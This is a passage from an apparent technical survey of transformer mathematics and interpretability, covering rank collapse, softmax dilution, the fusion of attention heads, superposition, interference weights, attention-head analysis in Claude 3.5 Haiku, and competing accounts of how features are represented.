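But if the tokens start at 2 and −2, each puts 99.97 per cent of its attention weight on itself, and the first layer reduces their difference by less than 0.1 per cent. The bound guarantees collapse only if r₀ is below 1/√c, which requires similar tokens or small weights. Dong and colleagues call the bound pessimistic because pure attention collapsed far more widely than it guarantees in their experiments, which covered three standard architectures before and after training.

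Their proof also assumes that every token can attend to every other, which is not true of a decoder-only model. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. It requires only that some token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens, as the first token does under a causal mask. If the weight matrices stay bounded, every permitted attention weight is at least some ε > 0. In each layer, the first token's vector then contributes to every token's new vector with weight at least ε, so over L layers the spread shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ε)^L, up to a constant.

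This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The smallest of n weights that sum to one can't exceed 1/n, so ε is at most 0.001 for a text of 1,000 tokens. The factor (1 − ε)^L is then at least 0.96 after 40 layers. The guaranteed rate is even slower if, because of a sliding window, the first token's influence has to pass through several layers.

### Skip connections, normalisation and MLPs

Dong and colleagues expand a deep attention network into paths through its heads, as Elhage and colleagues did for small models. With skip connections, one path bypasses every layer and delivers the original tokens unchanged. They use this to prove that the spread never falls for infinitely many settings of the weights. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so that attention does nothing. The result shows that collapse isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that a network can avoid it while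 making good use of attention. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a later proof that skip connections also need large weights to prevent the harmful effects of collapse.

Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, give a guarantee that covers a whole range of weights. Their layer multiplies the old vector by λ before adding the attention output, then normalises the sum. They prove that the squared spread after K layers is at least a^K times its starting value if the tokens start far enough apart and

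λ² > a(s + |λ|)²

where s limits the combined size of the attention and value matrices. For s = 1 and an ordinary skip connection, λ = 1, this requires a < 0.25, so the guaranteed minimum falls at least fourfold with every layer. Raising λ to 10 allows a to be as high as 0.82. The theorem therefore rules out complete collapse at any finite depth, but it still permits an exponential decline.

*Force without transmission* (2026) reports experiments in which weakening the skip connections of small transformers made their representations collapse to low rank. Adding a training penalty on low-rank representations didn't undo the collapse, because the penalty's gradient has to travel back through the collapsed layers. Restoring the skip connections did raise the rank again.

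Wu and colleagues proved that, with normalisation, whether the tokens converge depends on the value matrices. If these are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve all lengths and angles, the tokens still converge exponentially under fairly general conditions. With other value matrices, the tokens can settle into arrangements of any rank from one to full. Dong and colleagues had argued that normalisation plays no part, since its rescaling can be absorbed into the value weights. However, normalisation divides each token by a different number, and no matrix shared by all tokens can do that.

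A small example shows how a value matrix can do this. Suppose the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so that the averages are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The value matrix with rows (1.75, −0.75) and (−0.75, 1.75) sends these back to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging multiplies the difference between the tokens by 0.4, and the matrix multiplies it by 2.5, which restores it. An orthogonal matrix can't stretch one direction more than another. Wu and colleagues' collapse theorem for the case without normalisation excludes such a value matrix by assumption, because repeated stretching could make the vectors arbitrarily long, which normalisation prevents.

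*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* proves that, under its assumptions, LayerNorm preserves the rank exactly. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because rank is a crude measure of how similar tokens are. The tokens (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are almost identical, but together they have rank two.

For MLPs, Dong and colleagues prove only a looser upper bound. They multiply c by the MLP's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between inputs. So an MLP can slow the collapse by enlarging small differences, but because it processes each token independently, it can't separate two tokens that are already identical.

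Sharper attention also slows rank collapse, but it can lead to entropy collapse, in which large query and key weights concentrate attention on very few tokens. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) analyses both problems in untrained networks and shows how to choose the strength of the skip connections and the scale of the initial weights to avoid them.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

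Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet studied collapse in more detail by treating tokens as moving particles, in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023). Normalisation keeps each token on a sphere of radius one, and the layers become continuous time:

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ, with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)

Pᵢ removes the component along xᵢ, so each token moves along the sphere towards the weighted average of all the tokens. The basic model has one head, no MLP and no causal mask. Its OV matrix is the identity, and its QK matrix is β times the identity.

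*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) surveys the results. The central theorem is that in three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0, tokens from almost every starting arrangement converge to a single point. The proof uses an energy, the sum of exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) over all pairs, which never decreases as the tokens move, so the tokens must approach an arrangement where the energy is stationary. Every such arrangement except a single cluster is a saddle, meaning that some small push would raise the energy. Only a negligible set of starting arrangements leads to a saddle.

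Convergence can take far more layers than any real network has. Two tokens at right angles each give the other a weight of 1/(e^β + 1). For β = 1, the weight is 0.27, and the angle between them initially closes at about 31 degrees per unit of time. For β = 10, the weight is 0.000045, and the angle initially closes at about 0.005 degrees per unit of time. If one unit of time is one layer, 40 layers then reduce the angle by only 0.2 degrees.

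With many tokens and a large β, nearby tokens first gather into several tight groups in a time of order β. The groups stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β, then merge one pair at a time, closest pair first. At the depth of a real model, these temporary groups may therefore matter more than the final single cluster.

Where the model normalises also affects how fast tokens align. Rigollet compares the rates for tokens that all start at the same angle to each other. If the model normalises the stream itself after each layer, 1 minus the cosine between tokens eventually falls like e^(−2t). If it normalises only the copy that each layer receives, as Granite does, this quantity falls like 1/t². The rate is slower because the stream grows, as described earlier.

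Trained models show signs of clustering. Rigollet reproduces histograms from the language model ALBERT XLarge v2, where the dot products between normalised tokens move towards 1 from layer 0 to layer 48. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, which makes it closer to the theory than most models. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia text and found a strong peak near 1 in the cosines between tokens at layers 12 and 24. When they carried attention scores over from one layer to the next, the cosines fell and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 20.85 to 19.61. They also changed the weighting of the skip connection, so the lower cosines may not have caused the improvement. A cosine near 1 also doesn't prove that the differences between tokens are gone. The vectors (100,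 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but a later layer can easily separate them by their second entry.

Two papers relax some of the model's assumptions. *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) extends the analysis to several heads with different score matrices, and notes that all earlier rigorous results in this line of work concerned a single head. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) allows attention to vary over time under a causal mask. In the simplest version of its model, each token is a single number and every trajectory except at most one ends at 1 or −1, so the tokens can form two clusters instead of one.

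### How much weight one token can get

A different limit applies within a single layer as the text gets longer. Suppose all the scores lie between −B and B. A token gets the most weight when its own score is B and all the others are −B, so no weight can exceed

e^B / (e^B + (n − 1)e^(−B)) = e^(2B) / (e^(2B) + n − 1)

For B = 5, e^(2B) is about 22,026, so the largest possible weight is about 0.96 with a thousand tokens and 0.02 with a million. For this weight to stay constant, the range of scores has to grow by about 2.3 each time the text becomes ten times longer.

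Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this dilution, which they call dispersion, eventually affects every head that attends to the whole text. They assume a finite vocabulary and a network of attention layers and continuous feedforward layers. Because the vocabulary is finite, its embeddings lie in a bounded region. Each averaging step stays inside the convex hull of its inputs, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region to another one. The queries and keys therefore stay bounded in every layer, however long the text is. This bounds the scores, so all the weights must shrink in proportion to 1/n. Rotary encoding doesn't avoid this, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

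They also trained a small model with one head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. At those sizes, the head's weight was sharply concentrated on the right item, but the weights became more even as the sets grew.

How soon this matters depends on the range of scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest score in each head of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and found an average of 5.69. At that length, a head with this range can't put more than 7 per cent of its weight on one token. But the largest range was 14.78. A head with that range could put up to 99.8 per cent of its weight on one token in the same file, and up to 72 per cent with a million tokens. In the larger Gemma 7B, one head had a range of 32.74, which imposes no practical limit at any current text length.

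A small weight doesn't necessarily hide a token either. Suppose the values are independent random vectors of length one, centred on zero. With a million tokens, the average of the irrelevant values has a length of about 0.001, so a relevant value with a weight of 0.02 still stands out. The relevant part shrinks like 1/n and the irrelevant average like 1/√n, so for B = 5 the two become equal at around 485 million tokens. Real values often share a common component that doesn't average out, which makes the relevant value harder to distinguish. However, if many tokens carry the same information, their combined weight need not shrink.

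Several proposed remedies break one of the theorem's assumptions. Veličković and colleagues sharpen the softmax when the model runs, with a factor that adapts to the input. Giving all the weight to the top-scoring token can reduce accuracy, because that token may be the wrong one. Another approach multiplies the scores by γ log n, which lets their range grow with the length of the text. Rigollet describes how sensitive the result is to γ when every pair of tokens has the same cosine ρ. A token's own weight is proportional to n^γ, and the combined weight of the others is about n × n^(γρ). If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), the others' combined weight dominates and one layer makes all the outputs nearly parallel, while above that threshold each token attends almost entirely to itself. For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2, and the cosine between outputs is 1 below it, 0.8 exactly at it and 0.5 above it.

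We can also replace softmax with a function that gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses a family of functions called α-entmax and proves that k relevant tokens can keep weights of about 1/k at any length. With α = 2, four relevant tokens with equal scores each get a weight of 0.25 if every other score is at least 0.25 lower. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that applying softmax only to the k highest scores also avoids dilution, because k replaces n in the bound. Both methods depend on the scores to identify the relevant tokens.

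*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes document retrieval failures at the million-token scale to dilution. It studies remedies including scaling by log n, adding an empty slot that can absorb unused weight, and restricting attention to selected documents.

### Why several heads are not one large average

We can always rewrite the sum of several heads' outputs as one softmax average, but that average may need an enormous number of terms. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms* that sometimes no shorter version exists.

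Their example uses very simple heads. Each head attends to two tokens, whose keys and values are both 0 and 1. For a query q, its output is σ(q) = e^q/(1 + e^q). Three such heads with separate queries q₁, q₂ and q₃ output

σ(q₁) + σ(q₂) + σ(q₃)

and use six key–value pairs in total. To combine them into one head, we multiply their denominators. The product (1 + e^(q₁))(1 + e^(q₂))(1 + e^(q₃)) has eight terms, one for each corner of a cube. The combined head therefore has eight keys, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and the value at each corner is the number of ones in its key. If all three queries are zero, the separate heads give 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The combined head averages 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, which is also 1.5.

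A single head needs at least eight keys to match the sum of the three heads. As the query grows longer in a fixed direction, the sum approaches the number of positive entries in the query, while a single head approaches the value of the key with the highest score. The directions in which a given key scores highest form a convex region. If this region contained directions with different sign patterns, it would have to cross a plane where one entry changes sign. The number of positive entries jumps by one there, but the key's value stays the same. So each key can have the highest score for only one of the eight sign patterns.

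With d heads, the same argument gives 2d pairs for the separate heads and 2^d for the combined one. When d = 12, that is 24 pairs against 4,096. The combined head still needs 2^d pairs if we allow a fixed error below 0.5 over all queries. At an error of exactly 0.5, half as many are enough, because we can replace one head with the constant 0.5.

The theorem is much less restrictive if the queries are bounded and a small error is acceptable. Usami and colleagues consider a rescaled average of 16 such heads, with queries of length at most one. A single head would need 65,536 pairs to reproduce this average exactly, but the constant 0.5 is always within 0.016 of it. They also examined two heads from a version of GPT-2, each with 16 stored tokens. Any single head with the same storage would have an average error of at least 2.5 per cent, relative to the size of the outputs.

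### Signed and zero-sum weights

Differential attention subtracts one set of softmax weights, multiplied by a number λ, from another. This lets a head reach points outside the convex hull. In the earlier example with values (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, 0), no softmax weights could produce (4, 4). Now let the first set of weights be (1/3, 2/3, 0), let the second be (0, 0, 1), and choose λ = 1/3. The difference is (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and the output is (2.67, 2.67), which is already outside the triangle. Multiplying by 1.5 gives (4, 4). (As before, softmax can only approach the zeros.)

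Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, describe the reachable weights exactly for λ between 0 and 1. The weights must sum to 1 − λ, and their negative parts can total at most λ in size. If the weights are then rescaled to sum to one, λ = 1/3 is the smallest value that can produce 1.5u − 0.5v, a point beyond u on the line from v.

Zero-sum attention removes the uniform part of the weights. *ZeroS* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts by subtracting 1/n from each weight. In the same example, the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.332, −0.088 and −0.243, and the output changes from (2.30, 0.98) to (2.30, −0.35). If all the tokens have the same value, the output is zero, so the output of such a head depends only on differences between values. The head can't output their mean, but another head or an earlier layer can.

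Subtraction alone shifts the triangle by the mean value without enlarging it. ZeroS also splits the remaining weights into a part proportional to the scores and a nonlinear part, and rescales each with a learned gate. Lu and colleagues prove that the set of all zero-sum combinations is larger than the shifted hull, but that set allows weights of any size, while the gates limit how large the weights can be.

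Neither method removes the dilution bound. *SEMA* (2025) points out that differential attention also disperses, because both of its softmax maps do. The stability proof for ZeroS relies on the weights being of order 1/n when the scores are bounded.

An ordinary transformer can subtract one average from another. If two heads have the same value matrix and the second head's output matrix is −λ times the first's, their sum is exactly what differential attention computes, even though each head separately stays inside its own hull. An MLP can also get past the limits of averaging, so proving that one head can't compute something doesn't prove that a transformer can't. Dilution is harder to avoid, because the theorem of Veličković and colleagues covers all the global heads at once. They conclude that such a model can't reliably find a maximum in sets of unlimited size, but their result doesn't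 give a length at which a particular trained model must fail.

Skianis and colleagues tested where signed weights help. They began with the Backpack, a language model that predicts the next word from a weighted sum of fixed word-sense vectors. Later layers can't reshape this sum, so without negative weights the model can't subtract an unwanted sense. Allowing negative weights reduced perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52 in models with about 70 million parameters. In an ordinary transformer of the same size, differential attention reduced perplexity only from 21.09 to 21.00, in a single training run of each.

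## What trained weights and activations look like

The limits on averaging apply to any weights, so they can't show what the heads and neurons of a particular trained model do. To learn that, we have to look at the model's weights and activations, and if the model is small enough, we can look at all of them.

### A transformer that fits in a plane

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, one attention head, an MLP of 32 neurons and a maximum input of eight tokens. Its stream vectors, queries, keys and values each have two entries, so each can be plotted completely as a point in a plane.

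The vocabulary consists of the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The token after each plus sign must be the most recent even number, so "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +" continues with 6. All other tokens are random. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop and reduced the error rate after plus signs from about 90 per cent to nearly zero.

With 12 tokens and 8 positions, there are only 96 possible starting vectors, each the sum of a token vector and a position vector. In the plot of the token vectors, the even numbers are spread out at the top, the odd numbers are bunched together in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both. This suits the task, which requires telling even numbers apart but not odd numbers. The position vectors run in order from the first position at the bottom to the last at the top.

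The query of a plus sign has a larger dot product with the keys of even numbers than with those of odd numbers, and the dot product increases with the key's position. As long as position affects the dot product more than which even number it is, the latest even number gets the highest score. Softmax then gives it most of the weight, so the head's output is nearly a copy of that number's value vector.

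Mahajne and Moldwin fed every point of the plane into the MLP and the output layer and coloured it by the most probable next token. In the upper half of this map, no number stands out. The lower half has a zone for each even number. The plus sign's vectors start in the lower half, and adding the head's output moves them into the correct zone. In the example, the value of 6 moves the last plus sign into the zone for 6, and the value of the first 4 moves the earlier plus sign into the zone for 4.

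This explanation covers the whole route from input to prediction, although the map shows only what the MLP does at each point, not how its 32 neurons do it. The explanation also describes a single training run, and another run might produce a different layout. Mahajne and Moldwin sometimes describe the even keys as "closer" to the plus queries, but distances inside a head can change without affecting any score. Their plots of dot products don't have this problem.

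### More features than dimensions

The plane has room for six even numbers because only one is the answer at any time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied a more general case, in which features are rarely active but can occur together.

One of their models compresses the values of five features, x, into two numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

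Each column of W is the direction of one feature. When the five features are active most of the time, the trained model stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When the features are rarely active, it stores all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length one and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a bias of −0.31 would do the same to the two small positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct value to 0.69, which the trained model offsets with somewhat longer directions.

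The method fails when certain features occur together. If the first and third features are both active, the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50. The second feature has the largest dot product even though it is inactive. This kind of error is called interference.

If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only 2.3 per cent of cases. Storing three extra features can then be worth an occasional error. Elhage and colleagues point out that this works only because of the ReLU. In a model without a nonlinearity, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of the extra features.

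In larger versions, training arranged features into triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this regularity is partly specific to their toy model. The experiment does show that training can produce superposition. The experimenters could check this because they chose the true features themselves, whereas a language model has no known list of true features to check against.

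### Weights that do nothing or do harm

If features overlap, some of the virtual weights that connect them through the stream will be large by accident. Turner, Wu and Batson found such accidental connections in a trained transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They call virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour "interference weights".

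Researchers at Anthropic trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. Since its neurons are hard to interpret, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate it, and added back the transcoder's error so that the output stayed exact. They then wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of weights in the model itself.

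In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN". Each token's score is the sum of its scores from three paths, none of which ranks "E" first. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

The largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path goes to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

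Turner and colleagues measure each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change, in terms of KL divergence, without the weight. For a weight w to the score of token j, it is

½ w² × the average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activity of the weight's source, such as 1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise, and pⱼ is the predicted probability of token j. When s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 contributes about 0.00045 to this average. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 contributes 0.105, over 200 times as much. So a large weight may have almost no effect if other paths make its target very improbable.

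A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it increases the loss on average. In the second case, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when token j is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when it isn't. The weight is therefore helpful only if the token is correct more than 21 per cent of the time in these cases. Because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, Turner and colleagues needed up to a billion tokens of text to estimate the averages.

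The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes it from the top of the list and puts "E" second, after "T". But large weights can also be helpful, as in a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights go to fragments of Chinese characters.

In another case, two sets of large weights cancel. One feature responds to newlines in program code, yet its largest positive inputs come from token positions. The positions also affect the feature through attention, in nearly the opposite way, so the two paths together provide a roughly constant input. Looking at either path alone would suggest that the feature depends on position.

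Across the whole model, many weights are unnecessary:

| Virtual weights removed, least effective first | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45 per cent | 0.0001 |
| 70 per cent | 0.011 |
| 85 per cent | 0.070 |

For comparison, the original model's loss was 3.38. Pruning by size alone did much worse. But performance suffered considerably when only 1 per cent of the virtual weights were left, which is about the number of weights in the original model.

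In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average and 12.7 per cent had no effect. The rest were harmful, but their combined harm was only about 8 per cent of the combined benefit of the helpful ones. An estimated 2.4 per cent of the weights provided 90 per cent of that benefit. Even so, this tiny model has tens of millions of clearly helpful weights, so removing interference would still leave a long list to read. Turner and colleagues suggest that a different set of features might give a much shorter list.

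The "utions" example is convincing because it involves only tokens and output scores, not learned features that might be wrong. The cause is less certain. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to compressing thousands of tokens into 256 dimensions, but the loss was still falling when training stopped, and longer training might have removed some of the harm.

### Attention heads in a large model

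A large model has too many virtual weights to list, so researchers usually study selected parts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining attention heads on a broad range of text. Most of the paper's examples come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models.

Previous work on line breaks found an early-layer head that attends from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, this head also connects the parts of years and long words. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also connects word parts such as "interpret" and "ability".

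Luger and colleagues checked whether these behaviours also differ inside the head. They collected queries, keys and outputs from pairs of tokens where the head had a large effect, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The description "connects the parts of a year" was incomplete, though. When they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that didn't show up in the earlier examples.

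A head in the middle layers attends between places and people, but its pattern was hard to see in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues guessed that it picks out the item that doesn't belong. To test this, they generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in the same country when one of them is not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

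The queries and keys have a matching geometry. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query and the average key. This removes what all countries or all cities have in common. They found these mean cosines:

| Vectors compared | Country and its own cities | Country and cities elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | −0.47 | +0.01 |
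| Residual stream | +0.17 | not reported |

A country and its own cities therefore have somewhat similar vectors in the residual stream, but the head's matrices map them to a query and keys with negative dot products. This lowers the attention weights on those cities.

Changing a head's internal coordinates can change the size of the cosine between a query and a key, but not its sign. For example, the rescaling used earlier turns the query (1, 1) and the key (1, −2) into (2, 0.5) and (0.5, −4). Their dot product is still −1, but their cosine changes from −0.32 to −0.12. An equivalent version of the head in Haiku could have a mean cosine quite different from −0.47 and produce the same attention weights.

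Finding the foreign city is only part of what the head does, since it is also active in many passages with no obvious odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had added information about Zambia to the stream at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27. So the change in attention can depend on information stored at a token, even when the token itself looks irrelevant.

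Other researchers can now look for similar cases in open models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that the tool covers over 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Why one head can do several things

A neuron or head with several unrelated behaviours is called polysemantic. For a neuron, this implies superposition. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the stream, so if it responds to both years and newlines, later layers can distinguish them only with information from other neurons.

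A head can add vectors in many directions. For example, it might add a vector along (1, 0, 0) for years, (0, 1, 0) for parts of words and (0, 0, 1) for newlines. Because these directions don't overlap, later layers could tell the three cases apart from this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues don't know whether their three-behaviour head works this way or shares its directions with other heads. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

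The most direct test would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check that their outputs add up to the original head's output. Dividing the QK matrix into parts wouldn't be enough, because softmax makes the behaviours of one head share a total attention weight of 1, while three separate heads would each have their own total of 1.

The many directions that make this possible also make heads difficult to describe. A head with d_head = 1 computes its score as

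(a · x)(b · y)

where a and b are fixed vectors. We could try to describe it by naming two directions, one for the querying token and one for the attended token. But such a head can't match countries with their own cities. Suppose we want scores of −1 for each of three countries with its own cities and 0 for all other pairs:

| Score | City in A | City in B | City in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
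| Country B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Country C | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With d_head = 1, every row would have to be a multiple of the same row, but this table has rank three. Even if we subtract the average of each row and column, the rank is still two, and it grows with the number of countries.

A high-rank matrix can still have a simple description. The identity matrix has full rank but only copies its input, and we can describe the table above as "avoid your own cities". Finding such a description is hard. Luger and colleagues studied a head that had previously seemed to select the right answer to multiple-choice questions. On other text, it picks out whatever content is relevant to the next words. The features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. This suggests a single general behaviour, but they couldn't state it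 precisely enough to test on arbitrary text.

Several methods break a layer's attention output into features that each have one write direction. These methods could separate unrelated behaviours of the same head, but they also split a general operation such as copying into many features, one for each kind of content copied.

### Features as directions, curves or regions

These studies mostly describe features as directions, but there are at least two serious alternatives. The table shows how each account would describe a token 50 characters into a line of text.

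| Account | What an activation vector is | How it might store the count 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a positive amount | features for "35–55" and "45–65" are both active |
| Curved surfaces | a point on a curve or surface, one for each continuous quantity | one point on a curve that runs from 1 to 150 |
| Convex regions | a sum of weighted averages, one for each active group of reference points | an average of the reference points for nearby counts |

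#### Directions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a precise version of the first account. It assumes that every activation vector can be written as

f(x) = Az(x)

where the columns of A are feature directions and z(x) is a list of non-negative feature values. The list may be much longer than the activation vector, but at most K of its entries are nonzero for any input.

On this account, a feature can be a complicated function of the words in a sentence, such as whether the sentence has a plural subject. Only the last step, from the feature's value to the vector, has to be linear. The account also fits the architecture well. Matrices read the stream through dot products and layers write to it by addition, so every later layer can directly read a feature stored as a direction.

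It is unclear what the angles between features mean. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a model can write a feature along one direction and read it along another that is almost perpendicular. For example, the write vectors (1, 0) and (1, −0.01) are less than one degree apart, but the read vectors (1, 100) and (0, −100) recover both features exactly. The first read vector has a dot product of 1 with the first write vector and 0 with the second. However, these read vectors are so long that an error of 0.01 in the activation's second entry changes each reading by 1. The paper also proves that if all the read and write vectors have lengths near one, each feature's two directions must be close and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

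Yao and colleagues argue that the "linear representation hypothesis", the usual name for this account, is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Angles between features are meaningful if two models that differ only by a rotation count as the same, but not if stretching is also allowed.

#### Curved surfaces

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for curves. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the current line has 42 characters and the next word needs ten more. The line width is about 50, so the word doesn't fit and the model should predict a newline.

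Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream vectors for each count of characters in the line, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the averages do not lie along a single direction.

A curve has advantages over both simpler options. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line takes only one, but it must either be very long or place neighbouring counts very close together.

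Placing counts on a circle also makes them easier to compare. Suppose each character moves a point 2 degrees around a unit circle. To detect that eight characters are left, a head can rotate the vector for the current count by 16 degrees and take its dot product with the vector for the line width. For a count of 42 and a width of 50, the two vectors coincide and the dot product reaches its maximum of 1. If the count and the width were numbers on a line, their product would increase with both and would not peak at any particular difference.

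The peak on a single circle is broad. With 20 characters left instead of eight, the dot product is still 0.91. We can sharpen the peak by adding a second circle, in two further dimensions, that turns 12 degrees per character. The average of the two dot products is then only 0.05 with 20 characters left. But with 38 left, the second circle has made a full extra turn and the average rises back to 0.75. Gurnee and colleagues found a weaker version of this rebound, which they call ringing, in Haiku.

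They also found heads in Haiku that work much like the one in this example. Each head's QK matrix lines up the curve for the current count with the curve for the line width, at a particular offset. One head can't distinguish five remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can. Five heads in the first layer also create the curve for the current count together. Each writes roughly along a straight line, and the sum of their outputs is curved.

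The strongest evidence comes from interventions. In an early layer, removing the subspace that contains the curve had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average vector for the actual count with the average for a different count. Making this change in only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

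These findings are consistent with the directions account. Gurnee and colleagues first found the curve through ten features from a learned dictionary, each active over a range of counts. Two or three features are active at a time, and the ten together reproduce the curve well, apart from slight kinks. Dictionaries of different sizes contained similar features, so the division into ranges is not completely arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent but find the curve simpler, because a single rotation replaces a long list of interactions between features.

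The curve rules out some combinations that the directions account allows. With separate features, the formula allows those for counts of 20 and 100 to be active together, even though a token has only one position in its line.

The method is harder to apply when researchers don't know which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes until they saw from the dictionary features what the model was counting. For the more semantic steps, such as predicting the next word, they relied on features alone. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking tests on open models and found that how well they predict newlines varies and doesn't depend on size alone.

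#### Sums of convex regions

Fel and colleagues began with the directions account in their study of DINOv2, a vision model that splits an image into patches and turns each into a token. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 concepts on its activations, which have 768 entries. With eight concepts active per token, the dictionary captured over 88 per cent of the activations' variance.

Finding the outlines of objects relied on a tight group of concepts for borders. Recognising a rabbit relied partly on a concept that is active everywhere in the image except on the rabbit. This concept is no longer active when the rabbit is removed, so it isn't a background detector.

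But the dictionary didn't look like a set of nearly perpendicular directions. Some concepts formed clusters, and others came in opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts. Three concepts for position were active across the whole dataset instead of on a few tokens. Fel and colleagues therefore proposed the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. In condensed form, it states that each activation vector is

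x = Σ_groups Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ, with zⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zⱼ = 1 within each active group

The aⱼ are reference points called archetypes. Only a few groups are active for each token. For example, an image patch might combine a weighted average of animals that is mostly rabbit, one of positions that is mostly left, and one of depths that is mostly foreground.

Attention motivates the hypothesis because its output lies in a Minkowski sum of convex hulls, as shown earlier. That result doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the corners of those hulls are value vectors, which change with every image. The hypothesis requires the same archetypes for every image, and it concerns activations that MLPs and residual connections have also shaped.

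Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence from the model's last layer:

- Straight lines between two tokens quickly move away from the other tokens, while paths made of short steps between neighbouring tokens stay close to them.
- About ten archetypes per image reconstruct its tokens at least as well as the dictionary does, even though all the weights must be non-negative and sum to one.
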